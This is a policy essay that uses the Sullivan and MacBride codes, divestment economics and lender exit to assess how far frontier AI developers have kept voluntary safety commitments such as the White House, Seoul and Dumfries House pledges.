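The law required compliance and did not mention a grade, but Arthur D. Little's annual list was the obvious way to check a bidder's certification. If a company certified compliance while the list showed it in category III, a losing competitor would have had good grounds to complain, so a failing grade could lose a company the contract. Wilfully false certification was a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $1,000 or up to three months in prison. The fine was trivial for a large company, so the main incentive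 was the contract.

Suppose a supplier earned $300,000 a year in profit from Maryland contracts. Joining the Sullivan programme cost at most $8,400 in fees in 1985, plus paperwork that cost some companies more than $100,000. The Maryland profit alone would cover the cost of signing if the company could meet the standards cheaply. In the compliance condition, the purchasing law raised *L*, the loss from a breach. It did little to raise *q*, the chance of exposure, because Maryland relied on the bidder's certificate and the private monitor's list.

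One small state could not do much. After Nebraska took an early stand on its pension investments, David Packard of Hewlett-Packard said, "I'd rather lose business in Nebraska than with South Africa." The threat of lost business became more serious as large cities joined. But many city purchasing rules favoured companies that did no business in South Africa at all, so they had the same drawback as the Massachusetts pension law, in that a supplier could not win the preference by improving its grade.

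### Federal pressure, from threat to statute

The federal government influenced the code before anyone signed it. Congressman Charles Diggs held hearings on American business in South Africa in the early 1970s, and Seidman writes that executives hoped a code would ward off legislation limiting their investments. Although the threat of legislation required nothing of companies and nobody checked on them, it gave them a reason to prefer a code they helped write.

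By the summer of 1985 Congress was close to passing a bill that would have made American companies follow principles like Sullivan's and report in detail to the State Department. On 9 September President Reagan (1985) issued a milder executive order instead. It set out seven principles, including a minimum wage based on local living costs and the right of all employees to form and join unions. If a company employed more than 25 people in South Africa and did not adhere to them, federal agencies would no longer intercede with any foreign government to help it sell its exports. Losing this help would worry a manufacturer bidding for foreign government contracts much more than a company with few exports.

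According to an options paper in *JGR/South African Sanctions*, a folder of White House papers at the Reagan Library, a company could comply by "subscribing to the Sullivan code and its voluntary monitoring mechanism". The penalty would be the same as in the bill, but the government would not need a new bureaucracy to inspect workplaces overseas. Other White House notes at the library gave the goal as "to maintain voluntarism". In remarks on the day of the order, Reagan urged all American companies to join Sullivan's programme and told the ambassador to press those that had not.

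In October 1986 Congress overrode Reagan's veto and passed the *Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986*, which made almost the same principles a statutory duty. Employers of more than 25 people in South Africa "shall take the necessary steps" to implement the code, but only "should seek" to follow a further list, which included supporting the repeal of all apartheid laws. The president could require companies to register and could hire private organizations to help run the system.

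The Act punished companies for false reports but not for failing to implement the code. A company that lied in a report required by the State Department faced a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and a wilful lie could bring a fine of up to $1 million. The Act expressly ruled out any penalty for failing to implement the code, so a company could be fined for falsely denying that it had segregated canteens, but not for having them. The North Carolina commission called the code "essentially unenforceable", which slightly overstates the case, because a company that did not follow the code still lost federal help with exports. Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress set fines of up to $1 million for companies that wilfully broke its bans on trade and lending, so it could have set a stronger penalty for ignoring the code and chose not to.

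The tax change came in 1987, when Congressman Charles Rangel added an amendment to a budget law. Until then, companies could subtract taxes they had paid in South Africa from their American tax bill. The amendment ended this credit regardless of a company's Sullivan grade. The American Chamber of Commerce in South Africa estimated that losing the credit would raise companies' total tax from 57.5 to 72 percent of profits, so a company would keep $28 of every $100 in profit instead of $42.50, about a third less.

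| Federal step | What it required of companies | Who checked | Cost of failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat of legislation, 1970s | Nothing | Nobody | Possible limits on investment |
| Executive order, 1985 | Adhere to seven employment principles | State Department registration, with Sullivan's private monitoring as one way to comply | No federal help with exports |
| Anti-Apartheid Act, 1986 | Implement a similar code, and register and report if asked | State Department, with private contractors if needed | No federal help with exports, and fines for false reports only |
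| Tax change, 1987 | Pay American tax without credit for South African tax | Tax authorities | Not applicable: all companies paid, whatever their conduct |

By the late 1980s, federal policy gave companies more reason to leave than to comply. According to GAO's *South Africa*, a report by Congress's auditors, more than half of American companies withdrew after 1984. Direct American investment nevertheless rose by 4 percent, because companies reinvested about $199 million of their earnings. The 1986 Act's ban on new investment exempted reinvested profits.

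The employment code outlasted most of the other sanctions. Congress repealed most of the Act in November 1993 but left the code in force (U.S. Code, 2020). The code ended on 8 June 1994, when the president certified that a government elected on a nonracial basis had taken office (U.S. Code, 2013).

### The MacBride Principles

A second code relied on state and city governments from the start. In November 1984 Harrison Goldin, New York City's comptroller, launched nine fair employment principles for American companies in Northern Ireland, where Catholics had long faced discrimination at work. They were named after Seán MacBride, a founder of Amnesty International and one of four Irish activists who endorsed them. Companies were to recruit more people from under-represented religious groups, advertise jobs publicly, ban provocative emblems in the workplace and protect minority employees travelling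 to work. Signatories also had to report each year to an independent monitor.

Campaigners asked states and cities to direct their future pension investments to companies that endorsed the MacBride Principles. Once a state or city had such a rule, they asked it to stop buying from companies in Northern Ireland that had not endorsed them. Shareholders also put the principles to votes at company meetings. Eighteen states eventually passed MacBride measures, and more than 40 cities passed or endorsed them. Unlike Sullivan's campaign, the MacBride campaign did not demand that companies leave or that funds sell shares they already held. In 1998 Congress required recipients of American money from the International Fund for Ireland to comply with the principles.

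Critics thought some principles were impractical, especially the protection of employees travelling to work, and feared that the code would discourage investment where jobs were scarce. The code's effect is also hard to separate from that of British law. Britain passed a fair employment act for Northern Ireland in 1976 and strengthened it in 1989, and a public commission came to handle complaints. The campaign probably hastened the reforms of the 1980s, but its contribution after 1989 is disputed. Good conduct in Northern Ireland is weaker evidence of what investors achieved than good conduct in South Africa, because the law in Northern Ireland was moving in the same direction as the code, while American investors in South Africa were trying to improve workplaces against government policy.

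### Legal limits on local rules

A state has more freedom when it spends or invests its own money than when it regulates other people's, but that freedom has limits. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from repeat violators of federal labour law, because the state was in effect adding its own punishment to a federal system. The 1986 Anti-Apartheid Act protected states and cities from losing federal funds over their apartheid rules, but only for contracts they made in the Act's first 90 days. In 1988, after the University of Michigan sued, a Michigan appeals court struck down a state law that ordered public universities to divest. But Maryland's highest court upheld Baltimore's pension divestment rules in 1989.

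The most important ruling came after apartheid had ended. In 1996 Massachusetts adapted its earlier tactics to Burma, then under military rule. The state listed companies that did business there and let unlisted competitors win contracts with bids up to 10 percent higher. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma and let the president adjust them. A trade association sued, and in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law. The justices reasoned that a fixed state penalty weakened the president's ability to tighten or relax pressure on Burma, and that it punished companies for business Congress had chosen to allow.

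*Crosby* did not ban every local purchasing rule. The Court left open what a state could do where Congress had not acted, and it noted that it had never ruled on the measures against South Africa. It rejected Massachusetts's argument that Congress's tolerance of those measures implied permission. Congress can give permission explicitly, as it did in 2007 for states that wanted to divest from companies in Sudan. Because *Crosby* concerned foreign sanctions, it would not by itself prevent a state from buying only from AI developers that followed a safety code. However, a federal law on the same subject could create a similar conflict.

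### What private pressure achieved by 1984

The code grew mostly before the majority of state laws were passed. Seidman counts 78 signatories already reporting in 1977, and there were about 130 by 1982, the year Connecticut passed its law. By 1984 the companies had also agreed to lobby against apartheid. State statutes can explain little of this, because hardly any existed. Churches and private universities explain much of it, along with public universities whose trustees acted without an order from the legislature.

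In September 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a critic of the programme, complained that life had "become unpleasant" for companies that failed or left it, because the ratings were so well publicized. Heritage had reason to exaggerate the coercion, but companies were evidently feeling it before most states had legislated.

It is harder to know what private investors would have achieved if Congress had never threatened to act. That threat existed from the start, and executives had it in mind when they helped write the code. The record up to 1984 therefore shows that investors could make a code matter without a mandate, but not that they could have done so without the threat of one.

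Private pressure also seems to have stopped attracting many new companies by 1983. Only five joined over the following year, according to the Heritage Foundation, but the total rose by 50 in the year to October 1985. During that year, state legislatures were passing divestment laws, Congress was debating its bill, and television coverage of the uprising in South Africa was drawing more students into the campaign at home. A company that signed in the summer of 1985 may have been responding to any of these, and the numbers don't show how much each contributed.

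The federal mandate came too late to explain much of what the code achieved. Reagan signed his order on 9 September 1985, after the reporting year in which signatories roughly tripled their spending on community development.

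## When does selling shares change what a company does?

When a university sells its shares in Ford, the buyer pays the university, and Ford neither gains nor loses money. The finance economists Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier reject the common comparison between divestment and a customer boycott because a boycott reduces a company's revenue if no other customer steps in, whereas an investor can sell shares only if someone else buys them.

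Divestment can still hurt a company indirectly. If many investors sell at once, the share price may have to fall before others will buy. A lower price reduces the value of the managers' own shares and makes new money more expensive to raise. A company whose shares trade at $50 must issue 2 million new ones to raise $100 million, but at $40 it must issue 2.5 million and give away more of its future profits. A higher cost of capital, which is the return investors demand, makes some projects no longer worth building. Divestment can also make a company embarrassing to own, work for or buy from. The paper *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* accepts that social pressure can be as effective as financial pressure.

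Selling shares usually has a weak financial effect, because if the price falls only because some investors disapprove of the company, others will buy the shares at a bargain. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) cites a report of hedge funds buying the oil shares that responsible investors had sold. The more such buyers there are, the less the price falls.

### What happened to share prices

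*The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) is the main test of this in the South African case. It uses event studies, which compare how a share price moved around a piece of news with how it would normally have moved given the market that day. If a share that usually moves in line with the market falls 1.3 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent, the estimated effect of the news is a 0.3 percent loss.

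One study examined announcements of pressure from legislators and shareholders, and companies' own announcements that they were leaving South Africa. These announcements had little discernible effect on the value of banks and corporations with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. There was weak evidence that institutions held more of a company's shares after it left, so some investors may have responded to what companies did even though prices barely moved.

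Teoh and colleagues attribute the result to how little business these companies did in South Africa. If a company earned 1 percent of its profits there, losing those profits would cut its value by about 1 percent. News that raised the chance of this loss by ten percentage points would cut its value by about 0.1 percent. Large companies' shares often move by 1 percent or more in a day for unrelated reasons. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect but much weaker evidence against a small one.

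Two other event studies did find effects, but in opposite directions. *Agency Conflict and Corporate Strategy* (Wright and Ferris, 1997) found that share prices fell when companies announced they were leaving South Africa, while *Disinvestment from South Africa* (Posnikoff, 1997) found that they rose. Both measured how shareholders reacted to a company's departure, which includes the loss of a business, so neither shows what happens when investors sell their shares. Broccardo and colleagues cite a more direct test from 2020, in which share prices dropped slightly when a large responsible investor announced that it was divesting.

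### How many investors must abstain

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) presents an early formal model of divestment. In the model, some investors refuse to hold shares in polluting companies, so the remaining investors each bear more of the risk of owning them. They demand a higher expected return in exchange, which lowers the share price. A polluter reforms when the lower share price costs it more than cleaning up would.

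*Exit versus Voice* contains a similar model, which is simple enough to work through with invented numbers. Every company starts out unreformed and expects to earn $108 million. Its shares are worth $100 million, and the $8 million difference compensates shareholders for risk. Reform would cost the company $10 million.

If a fraction *a* of investors abstains, the others must each hold 1 / (1 − *a*) times as many shares, and the reward they demand grows in proportion. Until the first company reforms, the price of an unreformed one is:

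price = 108 − 8 / (1 − *a*)

The abstainers own no shares yet, so they would pay up to the full expected profit of the first company to reform, which is $108 million minus the $10 million cost of reform, or $98 million. A company gains by reforming only when the price of an unreformed company has fallen to $98 million. If 10 percent of investors abstain, the price is $99.1 million and no company reforms. The price reaches $98 million when 20 percent abstain. In general, the share of investors who must abstain is 1 − *p* / *k*, where *p* is the reward for risk and *k* is the cost of reform.

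| Investors abstaining | Price of an unreformed company ($ million) | Companies that reform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99.1 | None |
| 20% | 98 | None (the threshold) |
| 30% | 97 | 4% |
| 50% | 95 | 19% |
| 80% | 92 | 60% |

Above the threshold, the price falls more slowly, as 100 − 10*a*, because abstainers buy shares in reformed companies and each reform leaves fewer unreformed shares for everyone else to hold. In every row, the share of companies that reform is well below the share of investors who abstain. When half of all investors abstain, fewer than one in five companies reform. If reform cost less than $8 million, though, there would be no threshold, and a small group of abstainers could get a few companies to reform.

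*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* also puts the threshold above 20 percent, using realistic figures for polluters. Green investors held at most 10 percent of funds at the time, so the model implied that they had not yet caused any company to reform.

### What divestment adds to the cost of capital

The worked example overstates the effect of divestment because it starts with no reformed companies, so investors who abstain have to leave the share market altogether. In practice, they buy other shares instead. For example, they sell shares in an oil company and buy shares in a software company, often from the same kind of investor who buys their oil shares. Both sides end up with slightly different portfolios, and share prices barely change.

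Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how much this swapping leaves of the effect. They call the shares that responsible investors refuse to hold "dirty" and the rest "clean", and they calculate how much divestment widens the gap between the two groups' cost of capital:

increase in the gap ≈ *M* × *D* × *a* / (1 − *a*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

*M* is the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets. *D* is the dirty companies' share of the market's total value, so the effect grows with the amount of stock that other investors must buy. The fraction *a* is now the share of all investors' wealth that abstains, and *a* / (1 − *a*) is the extra burden on each remaining dollar. The last term depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares. If the two always rose and fell together, *ρ* would be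 1, investors would willingly exchange one for the other, and divestment would have no effect.

Berk and van Binsbergen used American data, counting a company as dirty if it was missing from a well-known index of socially responsible companies. *M* was 6 percent, *D* was 27 percent, *a* was 2 percent and *ρ* was 0.93. The formula becomes:

0.06 × 0.27 × (0.02 / 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.000044

This is 0.44 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. A dirty company with $1 billion of capital would pay about $44,000 more a year, which few boards would notice. The industry's own trade groups give the highest estimates of responsible investment, with *a* at around 33 percent. That raises the effect to about 11 basis points, or $1.1 million a year.

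For a serious effect, such as raising the gap by one full percentage point, 82 percent of all wealth would have to abstain, because *a* / (1 − *a*) in the formula would have to be about 4.6. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise conclude that responsible investors would need to make up more than 80 percent of the market. Their threshold is much higher than the 20 percent in Heinkel and colleagues' model because they asked when divestment would matter to companies in general, while Heinkel and colleagues asked when the first polluter would give in.

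When a company joined the responsible index, its share price rose by about 0.24 percent, which was not statistically different from zero.

Selective divestment should affect prices even less. North Carolina's first list would have included only five companies, which makes *D* tiny. Broccardo and colleagues also conclude that when investors divest from a single company, other investors buy its shares, the sellers buy something else, and prices don't change. A Sullivan signatory with a failing grade therefore had little reason to expect divestment to lower its share price.

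### Why voting can beat selling

An investor who keeps the shares can vote. In *Exit versus Voice*, shareholders care at least a little about strangers, and they hold a binding vote on whether their company should pay to prevent some harm. Suppose that prevention costs *k*, the harm is *h*, and a shareholder who owns a fraction *f* of the company values a dollar of other people's welfare at *w* dollars. This shareholder votes for prevention if:

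*w* × (*h* − (1 − *f*) × *k*) > *f* × *k*

The left-hand side is the gain to everyone else minus what the other shareholders pay, weighted by how much the voting shareholder cares. The right-hand side is that shareholder's own loss.

The chemical company DuPont faced a choice of this kind in 1984. It could incinerate a toxic chemical for $19 million or release it into the Ohio River, where it would do about $350 million of harm. DuPont released it. An owner of 20 percent of DuPont would have lost $3.8 million from incineration, and would have voted for it only if they were willing to give up more than about one cent to prevent a dollar of harm to others. Someone with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents. Almost anyone would give up 19 cents to prevent harm on that scale, so a majority of small, diversified owners would have voted to incinerate.

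Selling requires people to care much more about others than voting does. A seller gives up the higher profits of the dirty company, and buyers who don't care undo most of the effect on its price. If every company faced DuPont's numbers, an investor would have to value a stranger's dollar at more than about four cents before selling made sense. If nobody cared that much, nobody would sell and no company would reform. A vote avoids this problem because it works like a tax. Once the majority has decided, all the shareholders pay, including those who voted against.

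This result depends on most shareholders caring about more than their own gain and on their vote being binding. If most are purely selfish, selling does at least as well as voting. Edmans and colleagues point out that shareholders have no such binding vote in practice. At General Motors, the 1971 resolution on South Africa won 1.29 percent of the vote. The share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 20 percent in the first half of 2021. But BlackRock, a very large asset manager, opposed many climate resolutions in 2022, partly because it considered them micromanagement. Founders can also guard in advance against being outvoted by issuing shares with extra votes.

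Researchers disagree on whether responsible owners change companies. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found that socially responsible funds pick companies that already behave better and do not significantly change them. *Influence without Activism*, a study of environmentally minded public pension funds, found that companies cut their carbon emissions when these funds owned more of them, even though the funds did not file more proposals or vote against more directors. Managers may simply have tried to please these owners. Neither study provides much evidence about binding votes, because the investors in both made little use of their votes.

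### Rewarding the best company in a bad industry

Investors can also make their purchases depend on what a company does. In *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2022), Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier compare two policies for a large investor deciding whether to hold shares in a harmful industry. Under exclusion, the investor never holds any company in the industry. Under tilting, the investor generally avoids the industry but will hold a company that has taken a costly step to reduce the harm.

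Exclusion keeps the share price as low as possible, which slows the company's growth. But the company gets the same treatment whether it reforms or not, which Edmans and colleagues compare to paying a manager a flat salary. Tilting gives managers a reason to reform, because the investor raises the share price by buying shares in companies that do. A higher price also helps the company expand, though it still does some harm. Tilting works better when reform is cheap and effective and managers care about the share price. Exclusion may suit an industry such as controversial weapons, where nobody can do much to reduce the harm.

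Profit-seeking traders weaken both exclusion and the policy of buying shares to reward reform, but they weaken exclusion more. In the model, one such trader buys half of the shares the responsible investor leaves. If a company has 100 shares and the investor excludes it, the trader buys 50. If the investor buys 40 as a reward for reform, the trader buys 30 of the remaining 60.

The Sullivan grades made tilting possible. A manager could keep Connecticut as an investor by earning a better grade. Massachusetts practised exclusion, so it offered no such reward. Many activists wanted companies to leave South Africa regardless of their grades. If they were right that a company did harm just by being there, operating in South Africa was more like making weapons, and exclusion was the better policy.

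A more recent version of the paper makes tilting look harder, because Edmans and colleagues now assume that the investor cannot commit to future trades. An investor who cares a great deal about the harm will want to exclude the company even after it reforms, and managers who expect this have no reason to reform. The company reforms only if the investor cares a moderate amount. A statute such as Connecticut's made the promise to keep holding a reformed company's shares more believable, because officials could not change the statute on their own. Signatories still had reason to doubt that good grades would protect them for long, because other states were selling all their shares in companies operating in South Africa and activists were demanding the same.

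The effect of tilting also depends on what the grade measures. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) distinguishes companies' aspirations from their performance, which Arthur D. Little did not always do. For example, investors who followed its grades on union rights rewarded companies for stating that they supported those rights.

The Evidence-Based Investor, an investment website, draws a further argument for staying invested from the finance economists Hartzmark and Shue. A higher cost of capital makes managers care less about the distant future, when many reforms pay off. Suppose a cleaner factory costs $10 million now and saves $20 million ten years from now. At a cost of capital of 6 percent, that saving is worth $11.2 million today, so the factory is worth building. At 8 percent, it is worth $9.3 million, so the company keeps its dirtier one. Hartzmark and Shue therefore favour moving money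 between companies within an industry over moving it out of the industry.

### When lenders leave

Lenders can do much more damage than shareholders, because a loan has to be repaid. In July 1985, soon after the South African government declared a state of emergency, Chase Manhattan decided to stop renewing its loans to South African borrowers as they fell due. Other American banks followed within weeks. Much of the country's foreign debt was short term, and borrowers who had expected to renew it had to find dollars instead. The rand fell sharply, and at the end of August the government closed the stock exchange and the foreign exchange market for several days. On 1 September it froze repayments on about $14 billion of the country's roughly $24 billion foreign debt.

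When shareholders sell $100 million of a company's stock, the company doesn't have to pay anyone, but if a bank declines to renew a $100 million loan, the company must repay it by the due date. Selling shares also lowers their price, which attracts other buyers. When a bank leaves, the borrower has less cash to repay its remaining loans, so those loans become riskier and every other bank has a reason to get out early.

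Campaigners had pressed American banks over South Africa for years, but Chase's chairman, Willard Butcher, said the bank's 1985 decision to stop lending was meant to protect its assets, not to change the country. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project rarely changes anything, because other investors will step in. In 1985 nobody stepped in, since lending to South Africa no longer looked safe. A single bank that stopped lending on moral grounds would probably have achieved much less against a financially sound borrower.

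Chase also cut off South African borrowers regardless of how they treated their workers, so the decision gave no borrower a reason to improve. In October 2022 Lloyds became the first British bank to announce that it would not finance new oil and gas projects. Edmans and colleagues suggest, based on their model, that offering to fund only the best companies in the industry might do more to encourage reform. Such an offer has the most influence on a company that must keep raising new money, as an AI developer must if it spends more than it earns.

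### Why managers still wanted good grades

Companies competed to adopt schools and buy ambulances for the sake of a grade, even though share prices hardly moved, partly because the code was cheap to follow. Signatories reported spending $22.4 million in 1983, or roughly $150,000 each. For a company that expected to spend that much every year indefinitely, the present value of the cost was $1.5 million at a 10 percent discount rate. That is 0.03 percent of the value of a $5 billion company. Teoh and colleagues could not have detected a loss that small. If a typical share moves 1.5 percent in a day for unrelated reasons, even an average across 100 companies has an error of about 0.15 percent. The penalty for a bad grade could therefore have been too small to detect in share prices and still have been larger than the cost of earning a good one.

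Reputation is one likely source of that penalty. Broccardo and colleagues cite research showing that boycotts succeed mostly by hurting the target's reputation in the media rather than its sales. They add that a shareholder vote makes news at most twice, when it is announced and when the votes are counted, whereas a divestment campaign makes news each time a famous institution joins. This fits the Heritage Foundation's complaint in 1984 that the ratings had made life unpleasant for companies that failed. The reputation explanation fits manufacturers such as Borg-Warner less well, because few households bought their products by name, although they too had to recruit on campuses.

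Public contracts gave companies a more measurable reason to change, but much of that pressure came late. Maryland passed its purchasing rule in 1986, after the year signatories roughly tripled their community spending. Contracts help explain why a failing grade stayed costly in the late 1980s, but they explain much less of the signatories' earlier effort.

Executives also complained about the time the issue took up, which many called the "hassle factor". Suppose six senior people at a company each spent ten days a year on shareholder resolutions, letters from universities and meetings with church groups. At $2,500 a day, their time would have cost $150,000, about as much as the average signatory spent on the code. Executives could answer most of these inquiries by citing a grade of I, but that didn't work with activists who wanted the company to leave South Africa.

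Managers in South Africa had their own reason to want a good grade, since many parent companies tied their bonuses to it. A manager who paid for a classroom out of the company's budget could earn a personal bonus, and had little reason to ask whether the grade was worth that much to shareholders. This probably explains why some subsidiaries did much more than they needed to pass, but not why head offices wanted good grades. Reputation and saved time seem to be the best explanations for that before 1985, and contracts seem to have added to them later.

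All of these pressures were small, and they worked because the code asked for little. If a grade of I had cost our $5 billion company 3 percent of its value, or $150 million, instead of 0.03 percent, sparing a few executives some awkward meetings would not have been worth the expense.

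## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept it?

Frontier developers have made some promises that would cost far more to keep than the Sullivan code did. In 2024, 16 companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. A developer that kept this promise might have to shelve a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

### Three codes that governments arranged

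Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first collective promises, which President Biden's White House announced in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The text has eight commitments. Companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run the model. The other four commitments were to help people recognize AI-generated content, publish reports on what models can do and how safe they are, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

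The companies promised to publish reports but had no other reporting duty. Nobody was responsible for collecting or checking the reports, and a company that published nothing faced no penalty. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

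Within two months, the White House changed which models its voluntary commitments covered. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. If a company released its best model yet and it was slightly less powerful than GPT-4, the September version covered it but the July version did not.

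The G7 countries agreed a second code in October 2023 through the Hiroshima AI process. It lists 11 actions, many of them close to the White House commitments, such as testing models before release and investing in security. Governments wrote the code and invited developers to follow it, so it began with no list of signatories. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys recommended it to businesses as a useful starting point for showing that they could comply with later laws.

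The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a common reporting form for the Hiroshima code in February 2025. Twenty organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had filed answers by later that year. The OECD publishes the answers under each organisation's name but does not grade them, and an organisation that files nothing faces no penalty.

The third code, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East signed it, including xAI and China's Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Four more signed later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it would measure severe risks and when it would consider them intolerable.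 The companies wrote their frameworks separately, with no common form.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published safety frameworks. Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the promise to check, and some of the 12 did it late. The promise to stop is much harder to check, because the company itself decides when a risk has become intolerable and whether its safeguards are good enough.

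### Did anyone sign the Dumfries House Principles?

In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed a text with the participants in confidential talks. It published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December.

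*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and call caution at the frontier common sense. Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, and humans should remain accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles also call for AI's benefits and burdens to be shared fairly, and for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design".

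Press accounts differ on how far the companies committed themselves. The headline *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) suggests a deal, but the article notes that there is no list of signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the guidelines as "developed with" the companies. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* cites an AI Weekly report that no company formally signed and that royal sources spoke only of "voluntary support".

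The best evidence is the publisher's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (The Ditchley Foundation, 2026), which lists no signatories and mentions Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon only as employers of some contributors. In *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), The King's Foundation, which is based at Dumfries House, also thanked those who attended the summit and contributed to the principles. The companies therefore took part in the drafting, but none signed.

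Companies have not promised to follow the principles, so a company that ignores them breaks no commitment. The announcement also sets no reporting duty or penalty, and Ditchley says the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, welcomed the principles and said that developers had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". His statement is stronger than most of the principles, but it does not commit OpenAI to any particular action.

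Hassabis came closer to something an outsider could check. At the launch he called for an order of magnitude more resources and talent for safety and security research, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). A code could express this as a ratio, as Arthur D. Little did when it measured community spending as a share of payroll. For instance, a developer that used 2 percent of its computing power for safety research would have to reach 20 percent. Press accounts of the ten principles mention no such figure.

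The vague wording could still be made more specific. Sullivan's first text was also short and cautious, and he spent the next seven years making it stricter. The King said he hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation", and John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, suggested steps such as naming who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. But Ditchley has no list of companies to which new requirements would apply, as Sullivan did.

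### Scoring companies on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on any of these codes. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The three for red-teaming, for example, are whether the company tests internally, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the tests cover the listed risks. Scoring 16 companies this way took 480 judgements.

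A company earned a point if its own published documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers used blog posts, technical reports, safety frameworks and similar material published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They wanted each company to control its own score through what it chose to publish.

The companies' average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, equivalent to four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60 percent. These were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The rubric may partly explain their lead, since one indicator is whether a company takes part in a forum for sharing information.

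Apple's score is less damning than it looks, because the company had signed only five months before the cut-off. Under the Sullivan system, it would not yet have received a grade.

The 16 companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17 percent across three indicators. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned some points, and the other 11, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero.

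The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. The study's lowest score, for weight security, is therefore also its least informative, because even if every published statement is true, actual compliance could be anywhere from 17 to 100 percent, compared with 53 to 100 percent for all the commitments together.

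The promise to publish reports is an exception, because a company that publishes nothing has broken it. Seven of the 30 indicators concern this promise, including whether companies report their models' limitations and safety evaluations. A zero on these indicators is much better evidence of a breach than a zero on the others, unless the search missed a document or the company had released no model that the commitments covered.

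Some points were also fairly easy to earn. One indicator is whether a company advances AI safety research, which a developer with a research department would easily meet. Arthur D. Little's requirement on union rights was similarly easy to meet.

A high score also does not show that the commitments changed what a company did. The researchers searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for work finished before signing. OpenAI, for example, published an account of outside red-teaming when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House announcement. Union Carbide's record on racial signs left the same doubt about whether the Sullivan code had changed what the company did.

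Wang and colleagues recognize the problem and recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it. They also want governments to write more precise commitments and fit them to each company's business, since a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly uses other people's models.

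### Grades for companies and frameworks

The nearest thing to Arthur D. Little's annual grades is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute's staff collect public information about AI companies and send them an optional questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades each company from A to F. In the December 2025 edition, the panel graded eight companies on 35 indicators.

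| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people. The institute wants much stricter limits on AI, so it has an interest in low grades, but the outside panel sets the grades and the institute publishes the indicators.

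OpenAI could score 83 percent in one exercise and a C+ in the other because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had documented what it promised, while the index reports experts' judgments of whether a company is doing enough, whatever it promised. A company could do well in Wang and colleagues' exercise by promising little. A company such as DeepSeek that has signed none of these codes can get a D on the index, but it can reply that it never accepted the standard.

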